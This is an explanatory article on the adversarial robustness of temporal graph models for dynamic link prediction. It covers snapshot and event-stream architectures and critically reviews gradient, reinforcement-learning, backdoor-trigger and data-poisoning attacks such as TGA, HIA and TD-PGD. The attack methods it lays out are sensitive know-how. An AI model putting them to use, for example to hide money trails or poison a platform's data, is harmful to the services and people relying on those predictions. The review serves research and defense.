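# Adversarial robustness of dynamic link prediction: how temporal graph models respond to changed edges and node features

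## How temporal graph models predict links, and what an attacker can change

A dynamic graph is a network that changes over time, such as employees emailing one another, accounts exchanging money or customers buying products. Temporal graph models are neural networks that learn from a dynamic graph's history, most often to predict which links will appear next. Their adversarial robustness is how well those predictions stay accurate when someone deliberately alters the history. A structural attack adds or removes edges, or nodes together with their edges, while a feature attack changes nodes' attribute vectors. Attacks on static graph models came first. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Time-aware Gradient Attack on Dynamic Network Link Prediction*, presented what they described as the first attack on link prediction in dynamic networks.

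Two models can be equally accurate on clean data but vulnerable to quite different attacks, because they store information about the past in different places. This section starts with the data format, which determines what an attacker can change.

### Snapshots and event streams

A snapshot model represents a dynamic graph as a sequence of static graphs $G_1, G_2, \dots$, one for each day, week or month. Each snapshot is a pair $(A_t, X_t)$. The adjacency matrix $A_t$ has a row and a column for each of the $N$ nodes, and its entry $(i,j)$ is 1 if node $i$ had a link to node $j$ during interval $t$ and 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X_t$ holds a vector of $d$ numbers for each node, such as a summary of an author's papers.

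Many benchmark networks come without node attributes, so researchers have to fill $X_t$ with placeholders. *Dynamic Graph Representation Learning via Self-Attention Networks* (Sankar, Wu and colleagues, 2018) allows one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 in a position reserved for that node. *Temporal Dynamics-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Discrete-Time Dynamic Graph Models* (Sharma, Trivedi and colleagues) uses ten uniformly random numbers per node. A feature attack on such data alters these placeholders, so its result may not carry over to real attributes.

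An event-stream model reads single timestamped interactions in order. In its simplest form, an event is a triple $(i, j, t)$. *Predicting Dynamic Embedding Trajectory in Temporal Interaction Networks* (Kumar, Zhang and Leskovec, 2019) adds a vector $f$ for the content of the interaction, such as the text of a review or the amount of a purchase. *Temporal Graph Networks for Deep Learning on Dynamic Graphs* (Rossi, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2020) also allows events that change a node's attributes or delete nodes or edges. The literature calls snapshot sequences discrete-time dynamic graphs and event streams continuous-time dynamic graphs. Of the 91 models in *A Comprehensive Survey of Dynamic Graph Neural Networks* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 53 take snapshots and 38 take events.

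Researchers can cut an event stream into snapshots and are largely free to choose the interval. The Radoslaw data set, for example, covers about nine months of email among 167 employees of one company. Sharma and colleagues cut it into 13 snapshots of three weeks each, while Chen, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *GC-LSTM*, cut it into 331. A snapshot does not record the order of events within its interval.

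The smallest change an attacker can make depends on the data format. Against a snapshot model, the attacker can flip one entry of one $A_t$ between 0 and 1. Against an event-stream model, the attacker can insert or delete one event, choosing its timestamp and perhaps its content.

### From a history to a score

Future link prediction asks whether nodes $i$ and $j$ will have a link in snapshot $G_T$, given $G_1$ to $G_{T-1}$. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Graph Information Bottleneck*, describe the model as two functions in sequence. An encoder $w$ turns the history into one vector per node, the node's embedding, and a scorer $g$ turns a pair of embeddings into a probability:

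$$Z = w(G_1,\dots,G_{T-1}), \qquad \hat y_{ij} = g(z_i, z_j).$$

In their version, the encoder also receives the node features of the time step being predicted, so a feature attack can change one more matrix.

Scorers are usually simple. Sankar and colleagues multiply the two embeddings element by element and pass the result to a logistic regression. GC-LSTM uses fully connected layers to output a probability for every pair of nodes at once. JODIE, the model of Kumar and colleagues, predicts the embedding of a user's next item and picks the real item whose embedding is nearest.

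Most encoders are graph neural networks, which work by message passing. Each node collects the vectors of its neighbours, combines them with an aggregation function such as a sum, and updates its own vector from the result. Every further layer repeats the procedure, so in a two-layer network information travels two hops. The graph convolutional network (GCN), on which several temporal models build, does all of this in one line, here in the notation of Pareja, Domeniconi and colleagues (2019), in *EvolveGCN*:

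$$H_t^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(\hat A_t\, H_t^{(l)}\, W_t^{(l)}\big), \qquad H_t^{(0)} = X_t.$$

$H_t^{(l)}$ contains the node embeddings at layer $l$, $W_t^{(l)}$ is a weight matrix and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. $\hat A_t$ is the adjacency matrix $A_t$ with a loop from each node to itself, rescaled by each node's number of links. An attacker can change the result by altering $A_t$, which determines which nodes' vectors are combined, or $X_t$, which determines what those vectors contain. A new edge adds another neighbour's vector and, because of the rescaling, reduces the share of the existing neighbours.

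### Where time enters

A single GCN has no notion of time. Pareja and colleagues supplied one by letting the weights change from snapshot to snapshot, which makes EvolveGCN a weight-evolving model. A recurrent network (one that carries a state from each step to the next) computes the weights, in one of two versions:

$$\text{-H:}\;\; W_t^{(l)} = \mathrm{GRU}\big(H_t^{(l)}, W_{t-1}^{(l)}\big) \qquad\qquad \text{-O:}\;\; W_t^{(l)} = \mathrm{LSTM}\big(W_{t-1}^{(l)}\big)$$

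GRU and LSTM are standard recurrent units whose gates control how much of the old state is kept. The choice of version matters here because in -O the weight updates don't take the graph as input, so the sequence of weights is fixed after training. If the scorer also uses only the latest embeddings, it follows from the equations that editing earlier snapshots cannot change the prediction.

In EvolveGCN-H, an edit can affect later snapshots through the weights, and since all nodes share those weights, it can shift the embeddings of nodes far from the edited edge. The ways an edit can change the weights are fairly limited, though. The GRU receives only a summary of the nodes with the highest learned scores, and the first layer's weights respond to node features but not to edges, because that layer's input is $X_t$ itself.

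The more usual design leaves the weights alone and gives each node a recurrent state. Seo, Vandergheynst and colleagues (2016), in *Structured Sequence Modeling with Graph Convolutional Recurrent Networks*, give its shortest form:

$$h_t = \tanh\big(W_x *_{\mathcal G} x_t + W_h *_{\mathcal G} h_{t-1}\big)$$

The symbol $*_{\mathcal G}$ stands for a graph convolution. Their model, GCRN, dealt with signals on a fixed graph, and they tested it on video frames and text. Link predictors keep the recurrence and let the graph change at every step. GC-LSTM, for example, stores a hidden state $h$ and a long-term cell state $c$ for each node, and convolves both over the graph:

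$$c_t = f_t \odot \mathrm{GCN}(c_{t-1}) + i_t \odot \bar c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\bar c_t$ is the new candidate content, $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication, and $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are the forget, input and output gates, with values between 0 and 1. An edge edited in an early snapshot alters the states of the nodes near it. Each later convolution passes the disturbance on to further neighbours, while each forget gate below 1 weakens it. Which effect is stronger depends on the trained weights as well as the architecture.

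DySAT, the model of Sankar and colleagues, has no recurrent state. It uses attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes from the data and which sum to one. Within each snapshot DySAT averages over a node's neighbours. Then it averages over the node's own past:

$$z_v^t = \sum_{s \le t} \beta_v^{ts}\, W x_v^s$$

The vector $x_v^s$ describes node $v$ in snapshot $s$, and $\beta_v^{ts}$ is the weight on that snapshot. Every past snapshot contributes directly to the prediction, so an old edit fades only if the learned weight on its snapshot is small. The weights sum to one, which limits how much a single snapshot can contribute unless the attacker's edit also raises that snapshot's weight.

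Event-stream models need some way to carry the past without rereading the whole list. Temporal Graph Networks (TGN), the framework of Rossi and colleagues, keep a vector $s_i$ for each node, the node memory, and rewrite it whenever the node takes part in an event:

$$m_i(t) = \mathrm{msg}\big(s_i(t^-), s_j(t^-), \Delta t, e_{ij}(t)\big), \qquad s_i(t) = \mathrm{mem}\big(m_i(t), s_i(t^-)\big)$$

$s_i(t^-)$ is the memory just before the event, $\Delta t$ the elapsed time and $e_{ij}(t)$ the event's content; the function $\mathrm{mem}$ is typically a GRU or LSTM. JODIE is a special case with one recurrent network for users and another for items. Its user update is

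$$u(t) = \sigma\big(W_1 u(t^-) + W_2\, i(t^-) + W_3 f + W_4 \Delta_u\big),$$

where $i(t^-)$ is the item's embedding just before the purchase or post, and $\Delta_u$ is the time since the user's previous interaction. Between interactions JODIE moves the user's embedding forward as a function of elapsed time. Not every event-stream model has a memory: TGAT, another special case of the framework, attends over a node's past neighbours and stores nothing.

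TGN keeps updating its node memory after training, so anyone who can create events in a live system can also alter the model's stored state. It also processes events in batches, with 200 events per batch in the recommended setting. When several events in a batch involve the same node, one of the two standard options for combining their messages keeps only the most recent, so a well-timed event can displace the others. A later attack, MemFreezing, targets node memory directly.

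### One flipped edge

In a small example with four users, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev, a model uses three weekly snapshots to predict whether Ana and Dev will have a link in week 4. Ana is linked to Ben in week 1 and to Cleo in weeks 2 and 3. Cleo and Dev are linked in all three weeks. Each user has a one-hot feature vector.

The encoder is a simple recurrence on node embeddings. Each week it averages user $i$'s vector with those of the user's contacts to get $m_i^t$, then sets $h_i^t = \tfrac12 h_i^{t-1} + \tfrac12 m_i^t$, starting from zero. The scorer computes $p = \sigma(20\, h_{\text{Ana}} \cdot h_{\text{Dev}} - 2.5)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the constants 20 and 2.5 stand in for trained values.

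After week 3, Ana's embedding is (0.4375, 0.0625, 0.375, 0), with the positions in the order Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev. Dev's is (0, 0, 0.4375, 0.4375). They overlap only in Cleo's position, so the dot product is 0.375 × 0.4375 = 0.164. This gives a link probability of 0.69, so the model predicts a link. If an attacker deletes the week 3 contact between Cleo and Dev, Dev's embedding becomes (0, 0, 0.1875, 0.6875). The dot product falls to 0.070 and the probability to 0.25, so the model no longer predicts a link.

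| Change to the history | Dot product | Probability of an Ana–Dev link |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.164 | 0.69 |
| Delete Cleo–Dev in week 3 | 0.070 | 0.25 |
| Delete Cleo–Dev in week 1 | 0.141 | 0.58 |
| Add Ben–Dev in week 3 | 0.143 | 0.59 |
| Set Cleo's features to zero in week 3 | 0.023 | 0.12 |

The same deletion in week 1 has a much smaller effect, because this recurrence halves old information every week. A model that attends directly to week 1 could behave differently. Adding a contact reduces Cleo's share of Dev's average for the week from a half to a third. The feature change has the largest effect because Cleo is a neighbour of both Ana and Dev, so both embeddings lose their common part. The sizes of these effects depend on invented constants, and only the mechanism applies to real models.

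### The attacker's problem

Sharma and colleagues state the general problem for structural attacks on snapshot models. The attacker replaces the true matrices $A_1,\dots,A_{T-1}$ with altered ones, $A'_1,\dots,A'_{T-1}$, so as to make the prediction loss at time $T$ as large as possible. With the usual kind of constraint, this reads

$$\max_{A'_1,\dots,A'_{T-1}} \mathcal L\big(\hat y(A'_1,\dots,A'_{T-1}),\, y,\, E\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert A'_t - A_t \rVert_1 \le B.$$

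Here $E$ is the set of links under attack, $y$ holds their true labels, and $\mathcal L$ is a loss such as cross-entropy, which grows as the model puts less probability on the true labels. The norm counts flipped entries, and the budget $B$ limits how many changes the attacker may make. Chen and colleagues' attack paper considers the case of a single true link, whose predicted probability the attacker wants to minimise.

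The matching problem for features has the same form, with the edges left alone:

$$\max_{X'_1,\dots,X'_{T-1}} \mathcal L\big(\hat y(X'_1,\dots,X'_{T-1}),\, y,\, E\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert X'_t - X_t \rVert \le B.$$

Features are usually continuous, though, so this budget limits the total size of the changes, and a small change to every number may use as much of it as a large change to one. Edges are either present or absent, so a structural attack is a search over combinations of edge flips. Even in Radoslaw, a tiny network, the 12 historical snapshots allow 166,332 single flips and almost 14 billion pairs of flips, with each pair of users counted once. Nobody tries every combination. An attacker who can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each entry of $A_t$ can estimate which flips would do the most harm, and most of the published attacks on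 snapshot models start from that estimate.

The attacker's knowledge and access vary from paper to paper, so comparing results requires a few terms. The model under attack is called the victim model. A white-box attacker has full access to its parameters and gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this access and must either learn from the victim model's outputs or train a surrogate model and attack that, in the hope that the same changes also harm the victim model.

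Evasion changes the input to a trained model, while poisoning changes the data before training. Poisoning can affect the weights as well as the input, so an early edit can influence even EvolveGCN-O. Node memory makes the distinction somewhat less clear, because a false event that arrives after training doesn't change the weights but does persist in the model's state.

A targeted attack aims to harm predictions for particular links or nodes, while an untargeted attack aims to lower overall performance. Some papers use "untargeted" more loosely. The non-targeted attacks of Yuan and colleagues, for example, remove a type of link or add random noise to features without searching for the most harmful change, so a model that withstands them may still fail against an optimised attack. The demanding test for a model with a defence is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge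 of that defence.

### Reading the scores

Nearly all of this work reports AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For link prediction it has a simple meaning: the chance that the model scores a random true link above a random false one. In the GC-LSTM paper, Chen and colleagues compute it from $n$ such comparisons. If the true link wins $n'$ of them and ties in $n''$, then

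$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{n' + 0.5\,n''}{n}.$$

A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. The usual test set contains as many non-links as links, which favours the model because non-links vastly outnumber links in a real network. In the GC-LSTM experiments on Radoslaw, the old method of counting common neighbours reached an AUC of 0.84 but still made more than five wrong predictions for every link that existed. A high AUC therefore doesn't guarantee usable predictions, even without an attack.

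Attack papers often report the relative drop, which is the change in the score as a percentage of the clean score. Sharma and colleagues measured a clean AUC of 0.74 for DySAT on Radoslaw, and their attack lowered it by up to about 60%, which leaves 0.74 × 0.40, or about 0.30. A drop of 60 percentage points would leave 0.14.

An AUC of 0.30 is worse than guessing, because the model ranks the false link above the true one in seven comparisons out of ten. Random damage would tend to push the AUC only towards 0.5. The attack by Sharma and colleagues can push it lower because it treats each target separately, lowering the scores of real links and raising those of absent ones. The meaning of a percentage drop also depends on the clean AUC. A model that starts at 0.74 reaches the level of guessing after a 32% drop, while one that starts at 0.95 reaches it after a 47% drop.

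### Who could do this, and when

Ordinary users as well as criminals may have reason to alter a network's history. Chen and colleagues point out that link prediction can expose private facts, such as a romantic relationship, and that users might hide a close tie by connecting to someone unfamiliar or removing old interactions. They also mention financial security as a motive and include a case study on Ethereum transactions. Operators of fraudulent accounts might alter the history to promote products or hide a money trail.

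These people cannot all make the same changes. Someone with a fake account can add edges almost at will by following, messaging, reviewing or paying, but normally cannot delete a contact between two strangers. Only a user clearing their own history or someone with access to the records can delete past edges. Results that rely on freely deleting past edges therefore assume a stronger attacker than results that rely on adding edges.

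An attacker on a dynamic graph chooses when to change edges as well as which edges to change, whereas on a static graph only the second choice exists. Timing matters because, as Chen and colleagues note, the same link can contribute differently to a prediction in different snapshots. The attack objective above lets the attacker edit the entire past after seeing all of it, but a fraudster working in real time has to act in each interval without knowing what comes next and cannot undo the action later.

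Defenders can also monitor how the graph changes over time. An attacker who makes all the allowed changes in one snapshot creates a sudden burst of new or deleted links, and traditional anomaly detectors flag cases where the distance between two consecutive snapshots passes a threshold. A cap on the total number of changes does not prevent such a burst, so Sharma and colleagues tie the limit in their attack, TD-PGD, to how much the graph naturally changes at each step.

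## Hiding a link with full or limited access: TGA, reinforcement learning and the High Impact Attack

Computing gradients requires the model's parameters, which few companies release. Since 2019, researchers have built attacks that need progressively less access. The first needed the whole model, later ones needed only its answers to queries, and the most recent need only the data it will train on. An attacker with less access has to make more queries or more edits, or accept more failures. The published experiments allow only a rough estimate of how large this disadvantage is.

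### Full access: the Time-aware Gradient Attack

TGA, a 2019 attack by Chen and colleagues, hides one future link at a time. It targets DDNE (deep dynamic network embedding), a snapshot model without graph convolutions. Row $i$ of each past adjacency matrix lists node $i$'s contacts in that interval, and DDNE runs a GRU over these rows both forwards and backwards in time. Fully connected layers then turn the hidden states from all snapshots into one probability for each possible partner of $i$.

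The prediction depends only on $i$'s own rows, so the attacker only has to consider $i$'s own links. In Radoslaw, with 151 employees and two past snapshots, that leaves about 300 entries to choose from. This is much easier than searching for changes across the whole history.

TGA starts from a loss that involves only the target link $(i,j)$:

$$\mathcal L_t = -\big(1-\hat y_{ij}\big)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal L_t}{\partial S_i} = 2\big(1-\hat y_{ij}\big)\,\frac{\partial \hat y_{ij}}{\partial S_i}$$

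Here $S_i$ stacks node $i$'s rows from all past snapshots and $\hat y_{ij}$ is the predicted probability of the link. The factor $2(1-\hat y_{ij})$ is the same for every entry, so ranking entries by gradient size ranks them by how strongly a slight change in each would move the probability. But a flip from 0 to 1 is a large change, so the top-ranked entry may not be the best one to flip.

TGA therefore uses the gradients only to shortlist entries. Within each past snapshot, it takes the five entries with the largest absolute gradients and flips each one. It then runs DDNE on every altered history to see how the target's probability changes.

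The greedy version keeps the flip that lowers the probability most, recomputes the gradients and repeats. With two snapshots and ten flips, this takes at most 20 gradient computations. The traversal version branches from every candidate, because a flip that looks second best at first may belong to a better combination. Two snapshots, two candidates per snapshot and six flips give $4^6 = 4{,}096$ altered histories. With five candidates per snapshot and ten flips, the full tree would have ten billion, so the traversal is practical only when it hides the link early and can stop.

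Chen and colleagues tested both versions on four email networks: Radoslaw, the leaked emails of the US Democratic National Committee (DNC), the Linux kernel mailing list (LKML) and Enron. They allowed up to ten changes per target link. The table gives the share they hid of the 100 links that DDNE predicted most confidently.

| Network | Nodes | Random changes | Greedy TGA | Traversal TGA | Greedy TGA, additions only |
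|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radoslaw | 151 | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DNC | 1,891 | 0% | 93% | 94% | 88% |
| LKML | 2,210 | 0% | 73% | 77% | 76% |
| Enron | 2,628 | 0% | 83% | 85% | 69% |

The greedy version needed an average of 2.7 (Radoslaw) to 5.7 (LKML) changes per link, counting each failure as ten changes. The traversal version, which needs far more computation, hid at most four more links in a hundred. Links between well-connected people were sometimes much harder to hide. In LKML, the greedy version hid only 38 of the 100 links whose endpoints had the most contacts.

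The last column matters most for ordinary users, who can usually only add links. Chen and colleagues say this restriction reduces success only slightly, which is mostly true for the links in the table, but for Enron's best-connected links success fell from 86% to 20%. In LKML, the restricted attack did slightly better than the unrestricted one. The unrestricted attack could have made the same additions, so greedy search does not always find the best set of changes.

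Chen and colleagues compared TGA with FGA, an older gradient attack that in each round flips the entry with the largest gradient across all snapshots. FGA hid 54% of the confident links in DNC and 47% in LKML, against 93% and 73% for greedy TGA. They credit the difference to TGA's use of temporal information. But TGA also tests its shortlisted flips on the model before choosing, which FGA does not, and the experiments don't separate the two advantages. For the best-connected links in Radoslaw and Enron, FGA did as well as greedy TGA.

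The effect of a longer history is also too unclear to guide model design. In the preprint, greedy TGA was generally less successful when DDNE used four snapshots instead of two, and Chen and colleagues concluded that more history makes the model more robust. In the journal version, which covers six networks, they report that success generally rose with the length of the history, though the attack also needed more changes. The introduction of that version still repeats the earlier conclusion.

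The journal version also explicitly describes TGA as a white-box attack and reports a test in which Chen and colleagues added random noise to the gradients of some nodes. The attack's success changed little when the noise affected up to 20% of nodes, but at 30% it dropped markedly on Flickr, a network of friendships between users of the photo site. Approximate gradients may thus be good enough, which would help an attacker who uses a surrogate model. But noise on a correct gradient is a milder error than using the gradient of a different model.

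The Ethereum case study shows that an attack can be impractical even with full access. On 2,866 addresses and five monthly snapshots from 2016, greedy TGA hid 81% of its targets with 5.6 changes on average. Chen and colleagues imagine a user who disguises a coming payment by making transfers to suitable addresses. But the attack is also allowed to delete past links and insert new ones into earlier months, and nobody can delete or backdate a transaction on a public blockchain. A real user can only add transfers from now on, so their success rate would probably be lower.

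### Queries only: attacks by reinforcement learning

An attacker who doesn't know the model's parameters may still be able to submit histories to it and read its predictions. *Reinforcement Learning-based Black-Box Evasion Attacks to Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack for this setting. The attack is designed to make the predicted graph as wrong as possible, rather than to target a particular link.

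In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward in each state. Here the state summarizes the current, partly altered history, based on a ranking of the nodes by their number of links. Each action adds one edge and deletes another. The agent submits the altered history to the victim model and receives the predicted graph, and its reward depends on how far the F1 score has fallen. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted links that are real) and recall (the share of real links that the model predicts). The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, draws actions at random from a learned distribution and adds a bonus to the reward for keeping that distribution spread out, which encourages exploration.

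Fan and colleagues presented their reinforcement learning attack as the first practical black-box evasion attack on link prediction in dynamic graphs. It needs no gradients but takes millions of queries, according to Li, Pang and Wang's *Practicable Black-box Evasion Attacks on Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs* (2024). A service that limits or logs requests would stop such an attacker early.

Li and colleagues reran the older attack on every combination of three victim models (DyGCN, ASTGCN and HTGN) and three networks, with a limit of 3,755 to 5,000 queries per history. The attack did more damage than random edits in only three of the nine combinations, and in two of those the difference in F1 was below 0.002. Against HTGN on Haggle, a network of contacts between people carrying wireless devices, the attack lowered F1 from 0.975 to 0.960, while random edits lowered it to 0.808.

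Li and colleagues attributed the failure to how the attack represents its state. Each action alters the degrees of at most four nodes, so the degree ranking hardly changes and the agent receives almost the same state at every step. On one Haggle history, it ended up repeatedly choosing node 0 as both ends of the edge to add.

Their replacement uses a recurrent network (an LSTM) to process features of the altered snapshots in order, so that the state reflects each edit. It also trains one agent on ten histories in turn, pooling what the agent learns from all of them. This shared experience can amount to nearly 50,000 queries, so the limit per history understates how many queries the attacker needs.

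This attack beat random edits in all nine combinations, by between 0.003 and 0.086 in F1. It worked best against HTGN on Haggle, where F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.742, and worst against DyGCN on a Facebook network, where F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.965. An attacker can therefore use queries instead of gradients, but the benefit varies widely and is sometimes negligible.

Several features of the test favour the attacker. Each action changes the chosen pairs in all ten past snapshots, so it can alter up to 20 matrix entries. Li and colleagues attacked the same histories on which they had trained the victim models. For two of the three networks, they made the snapshots by deleting edges at random, so the attack was not tested on real changes over time in those networks.

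A more basic difficulty is that computing the F1 reward requires the true links of the next snapshot. A real attacker doesn't have these when the model makes its prediction and would need a substitute, such as the model's own prediction for the unaltered history. So the attack is black-box with respect to the model but, unlike TGA, it assumes knowledge of future links.

### Training data only: a planted trigger and the High Impact Attack

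The other route is to tamper with the training data instead of attacking the trained model. In *Dyn-Backdoor*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2021) planted a trigger, a small pattern of links spread over several snapshots, in part of the training data. The model then predicts normally until the attacker inserts the trigger into its input, which makes it give the answer the attacker chose for one target link. A generative network proposes triggers, and a link prediction model supplies the gradients for improving them. The paper reports success rates above 90% as its headline result, but the rate depended on the victim model, ranging from 63% to 100% for hiding an existing link on Radoslaw.

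That attack uses gradients from the training process, at least in its standard form. The High Impact Attack (HIA) of Jeon, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults*, does not use them. The attacker knows the task and has the clean training data, but doesn't know the victim model's architecture and never queries the model. HIA is a poisoning attack and, like the reinforcement-learning attacks, aims to reduce the model's overall performance.

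HIA first trains a surrogate model on the same data, using the TGN architecture with its node memory. The surrogate estimates the likelihood $\hat y_{uvt}$ of a link between nodes $u$ and $v$ at time $t$. It also gives each node $v$ an importance score $\hat s_v(t)$, which a small network computes from the node's embedding.

The attack also computes importance directly from the graph, by two main measures. Dynamically important nodes are those that are gaining links quickly:

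$$\Delta d_v(t) = \frac{d_v(t) - d_v(t-\Delta t)}{\Delta t},$$

where $d_v(t)$ is the number of links of node $v$ at time $t$. A user who was popular last year but has since gone quiet scores low on this measure. Structurally important nodes are those with high betweenness centrality $C_B(v)$, meaning that many of the shortest paths between other nodes run through them. A standard algorithm then divides the graph into communities, and the attack combines the two measures with $d_v^{\text{intra}}$, the number of links that $v$ has within its own community:

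$$\mathrm{Impact}(v) = 0.5\,\Delta d_v(t) + 0.3\,C_B(v) + 0.2\,d_v^{\text{intra}}$$

By default, 60% of the budget goes to fast-growing nodes and 40% to bridge nodes, which connect different communities.

HIA then uses the likelihoods the surrogate assigns to links to choose its edits. It deletes existing links with likelihoods above the 85th percentile if at least one endpoint is an important node, and adds links between unconnected nodes if the likelihood of such a link is below the 10th percentile. The victim model thus trains on a history that lacks some of its most regular patterns and contains many implausible links.

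Jeon and colleagues tested HIA on data from Wikipedia, Reddit, online courses (MOOC), the music service LastFM and a Bitcoin trust network. They measured mean reciprocal rank (MRR). The model ranks each true link among 100 random false ones, and MRR is the average of one divided by that rank. A model that always puts the true link second would score 50%. The figures below average their results over the five data sets.

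| Victim model | MRR on Wikipedia, clean → attacked | Average loss in points | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| JODIE | 63.2% → 21.9% | 15.3 | 40% |
| TGAT | 58.6% → 23.5% | 10.3 | 36% |
| TGN | 80.5% → 46.3% | 19.7 | 35% |
| DySAT | 66.2% → 38.5% | 12.4 | 31% |

JODIE lost the most relative to its clean score, while TGN lost the most points because it started highest. JODIE's relative drop was the largest mainly because it lost 65% on Wikipedia. Without that data set, its average drop is 34%, compared with 33% for TGN. JODIE and TGN both have node memory, but TGAT, which has none, had a larger relative drop than TGN, so the results don't identify memory as a particular weakness. DySAT, the only snapshot model of the four, had the smallest relative drop, partly because it lost only 17% on the Bitcoin network.

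The average relative drop over all 20 combinations of model and data set is 35.55%. The paper's abstract presents this number as the most the attack achieved, although it is the mean. Random edits of the same size caused an average drop of 14.69%, so the attack's choice of edits more than doubled the drop.

HIA's advantage was uneven, however. On Reddit, random edits lowered TGN's MRR from 72.6% to 51.3% and HIA lowered it to 49.5%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. In a separate test on LastFM, choosing nodes by their number of links lowered TGN's MRR to 16.2%, while choosing them by Impact score lowered it only to 18.6%.

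Jeon and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time, using TGN on Wikipedia. Choosing the nodes at random instead of by score raised the MRR under attack from 46.3% to 55.9%. The attack still did about 70% of the original damage, so the node scores account for the smaller part of the effect on this data set. Adding links without deleting any gave an MRR of 52.5%, about four fifths of the full damage, so an attacker who can only create false interactions can still do much of the harm, as in most of the TGA results.

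These results allow changes equal to 30% of the edges, a large budget for an attack that the paper describes as making few edits. For Wikipedia, which has 157,000 edges, 70% of them for training, this is about 33,000 changes. Jeon and colleagues found that the attack shifted the distribution of links per node only slightly more than random edits did, which they take as a sign of stealth. A platform that watches for false accounts or unusual activity would have other ways to notice the attack. Jeon and colleagues did not test HIA against any defence.

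### What the missing access costs

In *Dyn-Backdoor*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues provide the best-controlled evidence, because they changed only the model on which they built the trigger and kept the data, task and success measure fixed. On Radoslaw, triggers built on DDNE itself hid the target link in 100% of cases, and triggers built on four other models worked against DDNE in 85% to 99% of cases. For E-LSTM-D, another snapshot model, the success rate fell from 75% with triggers built on E-LSTM-D itself to between 15% and 44% with triggers built on other models. An attacker who guesses the wrong architecture may therefore lose almost none of the effect or most of it, and cannot easily predict which.

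HIA does not lose strength against models other than its surrogate. The surrogate is a TGN, yet JODIE and TGAT had larger relative drops in performance than TGN did. This may be because HIA relies partly on general properties of the graph, such as growth and betweenness, which matter to most link predictors. The later attack *LoReTTA* (2025) depends even less on a particular model, since it poisons the data without training a surrogate.

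In the tests by Jeon and colleagues, HIA did even more damage than TGA, a white-box baseline that caused an average drop of 21%. However, the comparison used TGA to degrade a whole model through its training data, whereas Chen and colleagues designed it to hide one link from a trained model. A white-box attack designed to degrade a whole model might well do better than HIA, so the result doesn't show that access to the model is worthless.

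The success rates of the three main attacks are not comparable either. TGA succeeds when one link drops below the prediction threshold, and it may alter the history differently for each of its 100 targets. The reinforcement-learning attacks must find one altered history that makes the whole predicted graph worse, as measured by F1. HIA is scored by a ranking against 100 random false links after the victim model has been retrained. The main experiments also have no data set or victim model in common. The TGA journal version and the HIA paper both use a network called Wiki, but TGA's records communication on the Serbian Wikipedia and has 46,300 nodes, while HIA's has about 9,000.

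Even the edit budgets are closer than the totals of ten and 33,000 suggest. TGA makes up to ten edits for each link it hides, while HIA's 33,000 edits average fewer than four per node in the Wikipedia data and harm predictions across the whole network. Full access is still clearly very useful for hiding a single relationship. A few well-chosen changes were usually enough in the 2019 experiments, and neither Li and colleagues nor Jeon and colleagues tested whether an attacker without access to the model could do the same.

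## Attacks that follow the graph's own rate of change: TD-PGD

The attacks described so far limit the total number of changes but not their timing. Suppose a history has 12 snapshots, and about 200 links appear or disappear between consecutive snapshots. An attacker allowed 240 flips could make them all in the sixth snapshot. Up to 440 links would then change between the fifth and sixth snapshots, and up to 440 again between the sixth and seventh, when the false links vanish and the deleted ones return. Anyone who plots the number of changed links per step would see the spike. If the attacker instead makes 20 flips in every snapshot, no step can have more than 240 changes.

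Sharma and colleagues turned this restraint into a rule, which they call Temporal Dynamics-Aware Perturbation (TDAP). In each snapshot, the attacker may make at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the number of changes that occurred naturally since the previous snapshot:

$$\lVert A'_t - A_t \rVert_1 \le \varepsilon\, \lVert A_t - A_{t-1} \rVert_1 \qquad (1 < t < T)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker is allowed 20 flips after 200 natural changes, three after 30, and none if the network hasn't changed. Unused flips don't carry over to later snapshots. The first snapshot has no predecessor, so the experiments set its limit to the smallest allowance of any later snapshot.

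The TD-PGD attack searches for the most harmful flips under this rule. An earlier workshop version, *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Discrete-Time Dynamic Graph Models*, uses the name Dyn-PGD, and Jeon and colleagues list the attack among their baselines as TDAP.

### What the rule guarantees

Let $S_t = A'_t - A_t$ be the attacker's edits to snapshot $t$, and let $d_t$ and $d'_t$ be the number of changes since the previous snapshot in the original and the altered history. The altered change is the natural change plus the new edits minus the previous ones:

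$$A'_t - A'_{t-1} = (A_t - A_{t-1}) + S_t - S_{t-1}$$

By the triangle inequality, the two sets of edits can add at most their combined size to the natural change, and can cancel at most that much of it. The rule limits their sizes to $\varepsilon d_t$ and $\varepsilon d_{t-1}$, so

$$d_t - \varepsilon(d_t + d_{t-1}) \;\le\; d'_t \;\le\; d_t + \varepsilon(d_t + d_{t-1}).$$

In the average over all steps, each natural change enters the error term at most twice, once for its own step and once for the next. The average rate of change $\bar d'$ therefore stays close to the original $\bar d$:

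$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,\bar d \;\le\; \bar d' \;\le\; (1+2\varepsilon)\,\bar d$$

With 200 natural changes per step and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the altered history averages between 160 and 240 changes per step. The step from the first snapshot to the second is a special case because the first snapshot has a separate limit, but in the experiments that limit is small enough for the averaged bound to hold.

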